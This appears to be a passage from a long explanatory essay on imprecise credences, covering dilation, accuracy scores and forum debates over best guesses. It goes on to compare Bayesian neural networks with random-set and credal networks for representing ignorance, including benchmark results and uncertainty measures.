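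Elga's argument also does not show which credence is right. Someone with a credence of 0.1, 0.45 or 0.8 would accept at least one bet, and Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several precise credences. The argument therefore gives someone who knows nothing a reason to bet as if they had a precise credence, without favoring any particular one.

### White's coin and dilation

New evidence can widen a credal set's range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. In an example Roger White gave in 2010, a friend knows whether a claim is true, and you have no idea. The friend paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes the claim on one face and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. You cannot tell which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim facing up.

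The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credences in heads and in the claim must now be equal. Your credence in heads was 1/2, and your credence in the claim ranged from 0 to 1. After you conditionalize, both range from 0 to 1. The same happens to your credence in heads if the negation lands facing up. You therefore know before looking that your credence in heads will change from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever side you see.

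White found this absurd. You know that the coin is fair, and seeing an unfamiliar claim on it doesn't seem to give you any evidence about how it landed. If your credence in heads should stay at 1/2, then your credence in the claim must be 1/2 too, as the principle of indifference recommends.

James Joyce replied that what you see is relevant because it links heads to a claim you know nothing about.

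| Credence in the claim | Heads before looking | Heads if the claim is up | Heads if the negation is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each member of the set updates as an ordinary Bayesian would, and its credences after the two equally probable results average 0.5. Two members move in opposite directions, but the interval does not show this because it is the same after either result. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an interval does not fully represent the set behind it.

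Even with that explanation, dilation can lead to bad decisions. Suppose you are offered a bet on heads that wins $15 or loses $10. Before you look, the bet has an expected gain of $2.50 under every member of the set. After you look, its lowest expected value is −$10, so under maximin you refuse it. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to see the coin, although you would not expect looking to do harm if you used any one member alone. Deciding beforehand to accept the bet whatever you see would avoid this cost, as planning did for Sally. Bradley and Steele (2016) prefer rules that only permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that can require it, as maximin does here.

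How often dilation occurs depends on how many propositions require a wide interval. Anna Mahtani's survey chapter, also called *Imprecise Probabilities*, discusses a principle that White formulated but did not endorse, that credences should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, but it comes from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. The principle still requires the whole range. Joyce's weaker version requires the whole range only if that range is all one knows, so it permits a credence of exactly 0.5 for this coin and keeps imprecision for cases without such a known symmetry.

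### Accuracy instead of bets

Another argument for additivity is based on how far credences are from the truth, rather than on bets. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.8 thus gets a penalty of 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false.

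Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Their total squared-error penalty is 0.16 + 0.36, or 0.52, whichever way the coin lands. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.50. Joyce proved in 1998 that, for suitable scores, any credences that break the rules of probability are less accurate in every case than some credences that obey them. This argument also applies to people who never have to bet.

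Joyce also defends imprecise credences, but intervals are hard to score. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects them to get a lower penalty than any others would. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no numerical score has this property for imprecise credences.

Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2017 that people who care only about accuracy have no reason to adopt imprecise credences. In a simplified case, suppose a score gives the interval from 0 to 1 the same penalty whether a coin lands heads or tails. A credence of 0.5 has a Brier penalty of 0.25 either way. If the interval's penalty is 0.25 or more, the credence of 0.5 is always at least as accurate. If it is less than 0.25, the interval is always more accurate, even for a coin that everyone knows to be fair, so nobody who cared about accuracy could have a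 credence of 0.5 in anything.

Defenders have answered in different ways. Joyce suggested that the accuracy of an imprecise credence may not be a single number, in which case some comparisons would have no answer. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler gave up the requirement that people always expect their own credences to be more accurate than any others. Jason Konek showed that certain scores favour imprecise credences for people who give enough weight to the worst case. Such people see a precise credence as a gamble that the evidence does not justify. Mahtani finds no consensus yet about how to measure the accuracy of imprecise credences.

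These results count against the idea that an interval brings people closer to the truth about the next toss. But the Brier score for that one proposition penalizes a credence of 0.5 equally whether it is based on a thousand tosses or none, so it cannot reward anyone for reporting the difference. A Bayesian would also score credences about longer sequences of tosses, where the probabilities for the two coins differ.

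### The forum debate over best guesses

Since 2024, writers on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have argued over these questions in connection with the long-term effects of people's actions. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, gives the main case there against precise credences, arguing that when the considerations on each side are hard to weigh, people have no reason for the added precision of an exact number. They can name a number if somebody insists, but that does not make it their belief.

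In one of DiGiovanni's examples, someone's credence that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. They then learn that an open letter supporting a pause has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000. This is slight evidence in favour, and it would be enough to decide the matter for a person whose credence was exactly 0.5. DiGiovanni thinks that someone whose credence is a range may reasonably remain undecided. Critics answer that a person who keeps changing their mind still has a credence at any moment, and that further thought moves it more than the extra 6,000 signatures do.

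In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton, another defender of imprecision, imagines a friend who puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Almost everyone would find the later digits silly, and Clifton concludes that the only question left is how imprecise credences should be. One commenter replied that ideal reasoners might have all those digits even if people cannot. Another said that the digits wrongly suggest that further evidence would barely move the credence. Even if 0.50496847 were the friend's exact credence, reporting 0.5 would raise the expected Brier penalty by only about 0.000025. The example therefore supports rounding more than it supports a range as wide as 0 to 1.

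A more basic reply is that nobody has produced a state of knowledge that a single prior can't represent. A coin of unknown bias is not an example, since a prior can assign probabilities to every possible bias. A critic would have to name a feature of someone's knowledge that no distribution can represent, however many unknowns it includes. DiGiovanni put the burden of proof back on defenders of a single prior by asking which one describes anyone's knowledge of the world a thousand years from now, and why that one is right.

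The theorems of Norton and Bradley meet part of this challenge. They show that no single distribution satisfies certain requirements, for example that credences should not depend on how people name or pool the categories. A Bayesian can still deny that a real person, given what they know, must meet those requirements. The Bayesian is probably right about a coin, but for the far future it is much less clear which categories anyone should start from.

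Defenders of best guesses also cite a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald. A policy is admissible if no alternative does better in some states without doing worse in others. Wald showed that, under certain conditions, every admissible policy maximises expected value under some prior or is a limit of policies that do. DiGiovanni replies that such theorems do not determine which prior to use, and that they constrain actions more than beliefs.

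DiGiovanni starts from maximality, a decision rule that lets people prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every member of the credal set. Critics object that this rule permits almost any choice. Andreas Mogensen argues that under maximality, people who weigh all future consequences have no reason to prefer a malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children, because saving lives affects population growth in ways that are hard to evaluate. DiGiovanni answers that maximality still forbids wandering blindly into traffic, and that where it doesn't rank options by their total consequences, people can choose on other moral grounds.

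The argument led to an essay competition in August 2026, judged by Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it attracted 76 essays and that the judges did not significantly change their minds. Elliott Thornley won first place by arguing that people with imprecise credences can rule out more options than maximality does. Suppose a coin's probability of heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and someone must choose between $40 in cash, a ticket that pays $100 on heads and a ticket that pays $100 on tails. Maximality permits taking the cash, because each ticket is worth only $10 at some probability in the range. But at every probability in the range, one of the tickets is worth at least $50, so the cash is never the best option. Tossing a fair coin to choose a ticket is worth exactly $50 at every probability, as with Raiffa's solution for the urn. Clifton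 found the argument impressive but replied that an option can be the best at one probability and terrible at another.

Vinding (2026) objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that, under maximality, a single probability function in the set can block a preference for an option that has the higher expected value under all the others. One of his proposed measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected value ranges and divides it by half the sum of the ranges' widths. An option worth $30 to $70 beats one worth $20 to $40 by 20/30, or 0.67. Clifton doubts that people know the limits of their credences well enough to use such a formula. Elga's complaint about midpoints also applies, because anyone who always picks the option with the higher score is ranking options by exact numbers.

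### The number to act on and the knowledge to report

Participants in this dispute often conflate the number people should act on with the state of knowledge they should report. Elga thinks the two cannot differ much. He argues that if it is always acceptable to have exact betting odds, there is no good reason to object to exact probabilities.

But readers of a report face other decisions. Someone deciding whether to pay for more tosses of a coin, for example, needs to know both the probability, say 0.5, and how much evidence supports it.

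Philippe Smets, who developed a version of the theory of belief functions, made this separation explicit. In his model, people hold and revise their beliefs as belief functions and convert them into probabilities only when they have to act. They do this by dividing each mass equally among the possibilities in its set. The detective whose witness saw somebody tall assigns a mass of 0.8 to suspects A and B together and 0.2 to all three. For a decision, A and B would each get a probability of 0.47 and C would get 0.07. The detective's report would still give A a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

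Dividing the masses equally applies the principle of indifference again, so the principle's paradoxes return whenever the person has to act, though they don't affect the beliefs the person reports.

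## Ignorance in Bayesian and set-valued neural networks

Manchingal and colleagues direct their criticism at machine learning and support it with experiments in which image classifiers with set-valued outputs did better than Bayesian ones. But those experiments mostly measure how well networks classify images and detect unfamiliar ones, and a network can do both without representing ignorance.

### How a Bayesian neural network works

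A neural network converts an input, such as a photograph, into a probability for each possible label. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which can number in the millions. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights that fits the labelled examples well. A Bayesian neural network instead starts from a prior over the weights, usually a separate bell curve around zero for each weight, and updates it on the examples. Its prediction for a new photograph is the average of the predictions from all possible sets of weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability.

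Nobody can calculate that average exactly for a network of useful size. Most researchers replace the posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute, such as a bell curve around one good set of weights. A popular alternative is the deep ensemble, in which researchers train several ordinary networks from different random starting weights and average their predictions.

Manchingal and colleagues object that averaging blurs the difference between knowing and not knowing. Suppose half of the sampled networks give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0. The average is 0.5, just as it would be if every network gave 0.5. Researchers can still distinguish the two cases by looking at the individual predictions. A standard measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is one bit in both cases, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference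 is the mutual information, the amount we would learn about the label from knowing the right weights. It is one bit when the networks split evenly between 1 and 0, and zero when they all give 0.5.

Mutual information also distinguishes the three coins that all have a 0.5 probability of heads. For the next toss, it is 0.28 bits for the untossed coin, 0.16 for the coin tossed twice and 0.0007 for the coin tossed a thousand times. Researchers usually call this part of the uncertainty epistemic and the rest aleatoric.

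### Sampling the posterior accurately

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, studied how Bayesian networks behave when the approximation to the posterior is good, regardless of how much computation it takes. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the true posterior if it runs for long enough, on 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, this took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

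The resulting networks were more accurate than an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks on both photographs and film reviews. They were also slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. The choice of prior mattered less than critics had expected, since every prior width tested gave better results than ordinary training.

The same networks did badly when the test photographs were blurred or noisy. In the worst case, with heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single network with ordinary training. On clean images, the Bayesian average was more accurate by over five percentage points.

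### Weights that keep their prior

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights about which the training data provide no evidence. Their simplest example uses MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. Black pixels have the value zero, so the weights that multiply them don't affect the network's predictions on these images. The likelihood is therefore the same whatever values those weights take, and their posterior is exactly their prior.

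This does no harm until a test image has noise in its corners. Suppose 100 corner pixels turn grey, with a value of 0.5 each, and their weights have independent priors with a standard deviation of 1. Together, the pixels add a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 to a unit's total input. Averaging over the posterior doesn't cancel this out, because many networks replace negative totals with zero. If the total was 1 before the noise, the unit's average output rises from 1 to about 2.5. Ordinary training avoids the problem because its penalty on large weights pushes useless ones to zero.

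The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. Small data sets contain many such accidental regularities, and Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks can do worse than ordinary ones when there are very few training examples. Approximations that need less computation often do better on corrupted images because they stay close to the weights that ordinary training finds.

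As a partial remedy, they proposed a prior that restricts how much the weights can vary in directions in which the training images hardly vary. It helped with most kinds of corruption. Using this prior means assuming that whatever never changed in training does not matter, which is sensible for the corners of a digit image but would be dangerous for a warning light that never came on during training.

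Some uncertainty about weights is harmless. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) cites David Rügamer's work from the same year as showing that weights can remain uncertain even when the data completely determine the network's predictions. Uncertainty about the corner weights is a problem because those weights affect predictions for new images.

### Networks that output sets

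A credal network gives a lower and an upper probability for each label. The simplest kind, the credal wrapper, takes the individual predictions of a Bayesian neural network or an ensemble, without averaging them, and reports the lowest and highest probability for each label. If three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the wrapper reports the range 0.2 to 0.8. Manchingal and colleagues count the wrapper among the alternatives to Bayesian methods, although its range can come entirely from a Bayesian posterior.

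*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) uses belief functions instead. The network has an output for each single label and for certain groups of labels, such as "cat or dog". Ten labels can form 1,023 groups, counting single labels, so the network has outputs only for the ten labels and 20 larger groups whose members an already trained network tends to confuse. During training, the target is 1 for every group that contains the right label and 0 for the others.

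The outputs are then converted into masses by subtraction. If "cat" gets 0.3, "dog" gets 0.2 and "cat or dog" gets 0.9, subtracting the first two from the third leaves a mass of 0.4 that the network has not divided between the two labels. To give a single answer, the network splits each set's mass equally among its members, as Smets proposed, so "cat" gets 0.5. The gap between a label's belief and its plausibility measures ignorance.

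Manchingal and colleagues' network has no prior over its weights, which they present as an advantage. But its starting weights, the choice of groups and the training procedure still influence what it does with images unlike any it has seen.

### The benchmark

The random-set paper compares this network with two Bayesian networks, two ensemble methods and an ordinary network. The table gives the paper's results for CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The last two columns show how often an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one; guessing would give 50%. The unfamiliar images are house numbers in one test and outdoor scenes in the other.

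| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error | House numbers | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set | 93.5% | 4.84 | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 92.7% | 4.82 | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 6.69 | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| Epistemic neural network (a cheaper ensemble method) | 91.6% | 5.56 | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Bayesian, Laplace approximation | 90.0% | 5.85 | 88.1% | 82.2% |
| Bayesian, function-space approximation | 80.3% | 5.21 | 80.6% | 74.3% |

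The random-set network also came first on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. Its accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 78.8% for the deep ensemble, and its calibration error was 14 points, compared with 19. With unfamiliar images chosen to be difficult, it scored 60%, only modestly better than guessing, while the ensemble scored 55% and the Laplace network 41%.

These results are good for the random-set network but are weak evidence against Bayesian posteriors. The ordinary network has no posterior and also gives a single probability distribution, yet it beats both Bayesian networks on accuracy and on both detection tests. The use of single distributions therefore cannot explain the Bayesian networks' poor results. The approximations or the training are a more likely cause. Manchingal and colleagues trained all the networks for the same number of rounds and did not tune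 each one separately, because they thought this was fairer.

The results depend heavily on such choices. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the Laplace network's accuracy was 59.9% in this comparison, almost 12 points behind the random-set network. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.3% for the Laplace network, slightly ahead of the random-set network. When Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior accurately, the Bayesian network detected house numbers better than a deep ensemble, by 88% to 85%, which reverses the order in the table. They used a smaller network and different training, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those in the table.

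The speed comparison has a similar problem. The deep ensemble reportedly takes 13 seconds per image and the ordinary network 1.9 milliseconds. Running five ordinary networks in turn should take about 10 milliseconds, so most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the ensemble. The ensemble took five times as long to train as the ordinary network, as expected.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

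The benchmark also reduced every prediction to a single distribution before scoring it. It converted the random-set network's masses to ordinary probabilities and used their entropy as the uncertainty score. For the Bayesian networks, it used the entropy of the averaged prediction. That entropy includes the mutual information but does not separate it from the rest, so disagreement between the sampled networks counts the same as randomness. The benchmark therefore did not test either kind of network on the feature that is supposed to represent ignorance.

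A detector can recognise unfamiliar images without a credal set or a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues also tried a specialised method that calculates how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. It recognised house numbers as unfamiliar 99% of the time by the same measure, well ahead of their Bayesian network.

The widths of the random-set network's ranges are more direct evidence. A vacuous belief function would have a width of 1. For the network's most likely label, the average width was 0.007 on familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.26 on house numbers and 0.59 on outdoor scenes, so the network becomes less definite about unfamiliar images. But a network trained only on handwritten digits had an average width of 0.07 when shown pictures of clothing.

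### Why ignorance is hard to score

A second-order prediction, such as a credal set or a distribution over a coin's chance of heads, describes which probabilities might be right. Such predictions are hard to score because we observe only outcomes, not their underlying probabilities.

For one toss, the Brier score gives the untossed coin's Beta(1, 1) and the well-tested coin's Beta(501, 501) the same penalty, 0.25, because it uses only their means. Averaging the penalty over all the chances in each distribution adds the variance, giving 0.333 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.250 for Beta(501, 501). This averaged score penalises expressing ignorance even when no toss has been seen, so a network trained to minimise it would learn to give narrow distributions.

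Young summarises a 2022 study by Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman as showing that minimising a loss does not reward a network for representing its second-order uncertainty faithfully.

Random-set networks have a similar problem. Suppose a network is trained on ten images that it cannot tell apart, six labelled "cat" and four "dog". Its loss is lowest when its output for each set of labels equals the share of images whose label is in that set, which is 0.6 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat or dog". The mass left for the pair is 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0, so a network that fully minimised this loss would give an ordinary probability distribution. It would give the same distribution after 10,000 images in these proportions, and so treat weak evidence like strong evidence. Real networks don't reach this minimum everywhere, and the widths they output come from that shortfall and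 from how they generalise.

The 2025 evaluation paper tries to score sets directly. Its penalty is

distance + λ × non-specificity.

The distance is from the correct label to the nearest distribution in the set, and the non-specificity grows with the size of the groups with mass. The user chooses λ. Manchingal and colleagues recommend a low value when a system can decline to answer, as in diagnosing crop diseases from drone images, and a high value when it must act, as in a self-driving car.

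The ranking depends on λ. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble ranks first at every reported value from 0.1 to 0.9. The random-set network ranks first only at 1, with a penalty of 0.407, compared with 0.409 for the Laplace network and 0.415 for the ensemble. With λ at 0.1, a network that always answered "any of the ten labels" would have a penalty of 0.23, lower than the random-set network's 0.40. With λ at 1, averaging the ensemble's predictions into one distribution lowers its penalty from 0.415 to 0.195, so the measure favors the same averaging that the critics blame for hiding ignorance. In their position paper, Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that the field still has no accepted measure for comparing such predictions.

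One could also train the same network on more and more images and check whether its epistemic uncertainty shrinks. Researchers have used this test for other methods, but it assumes that more data of the same kind would remove the ignorance.

### Reducible by which data?

Young shows that this assumption can fail. His example can be restated with two coins. A silver coin is fair, and a copper coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Someone must predict the copper coin but can toss only the silver one. After a million silver tosses, the mutual information between the copper coin's type and its next toss is still one bit, though a single copper toss would reduce it to zero.

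All of this uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure, but none of it is by the usual definition, under which epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data would remove. Young concludes that the measure and the definition are incompatible. He divides uncertainty into what no data would remove, what more of the same data would remove, and what only data from a different source would remove. Uncertainty about the corner weights belongs to the last group, because more digits with black corners would provide no information about those weights.

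An obvious reply is that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data or other. Young accepts this reading but points out that one must then specify which data. Many automated systems don't, and respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, which for the coins would mean more silver tosses.

New information can even turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and hides them. We would learn nothing about one coin by seeing the other, so the uncertainty about each is aleatoric with respect to the other. Once we learn that the coins match, seeing either one would reveal the other. The same one bit of uncertainty about each coin is then epistemic, even though we can't predict either coin any better than before.

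Young also finds that ensembles can mismeasure ignorance. In one experiment, the copper coin lands on its less common side 10% of the time, which makes the true mutual information 0.53 bits. Eight small networks were trained to predict the coin, and the mutual information estimated from their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because each network had correctly learned to output 0.5. When many models fit the data perfectly, the disagreement depends instead on the networks' starting weights. In a linear model, doubling the spread of those weights quadruples the ensemble's variance, even though the evidence is the same.

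A faithful sample from the Bayesian posterior would give the right figure for the copper coin, because half of its members would have a probability of heads of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The error therefore occurs because the ensemble approximates the posterior poorly. Replacing the average with a set would not fix this, since a credal wrapper around eight networks that all output 0.5 would produce a range of almost zero width.
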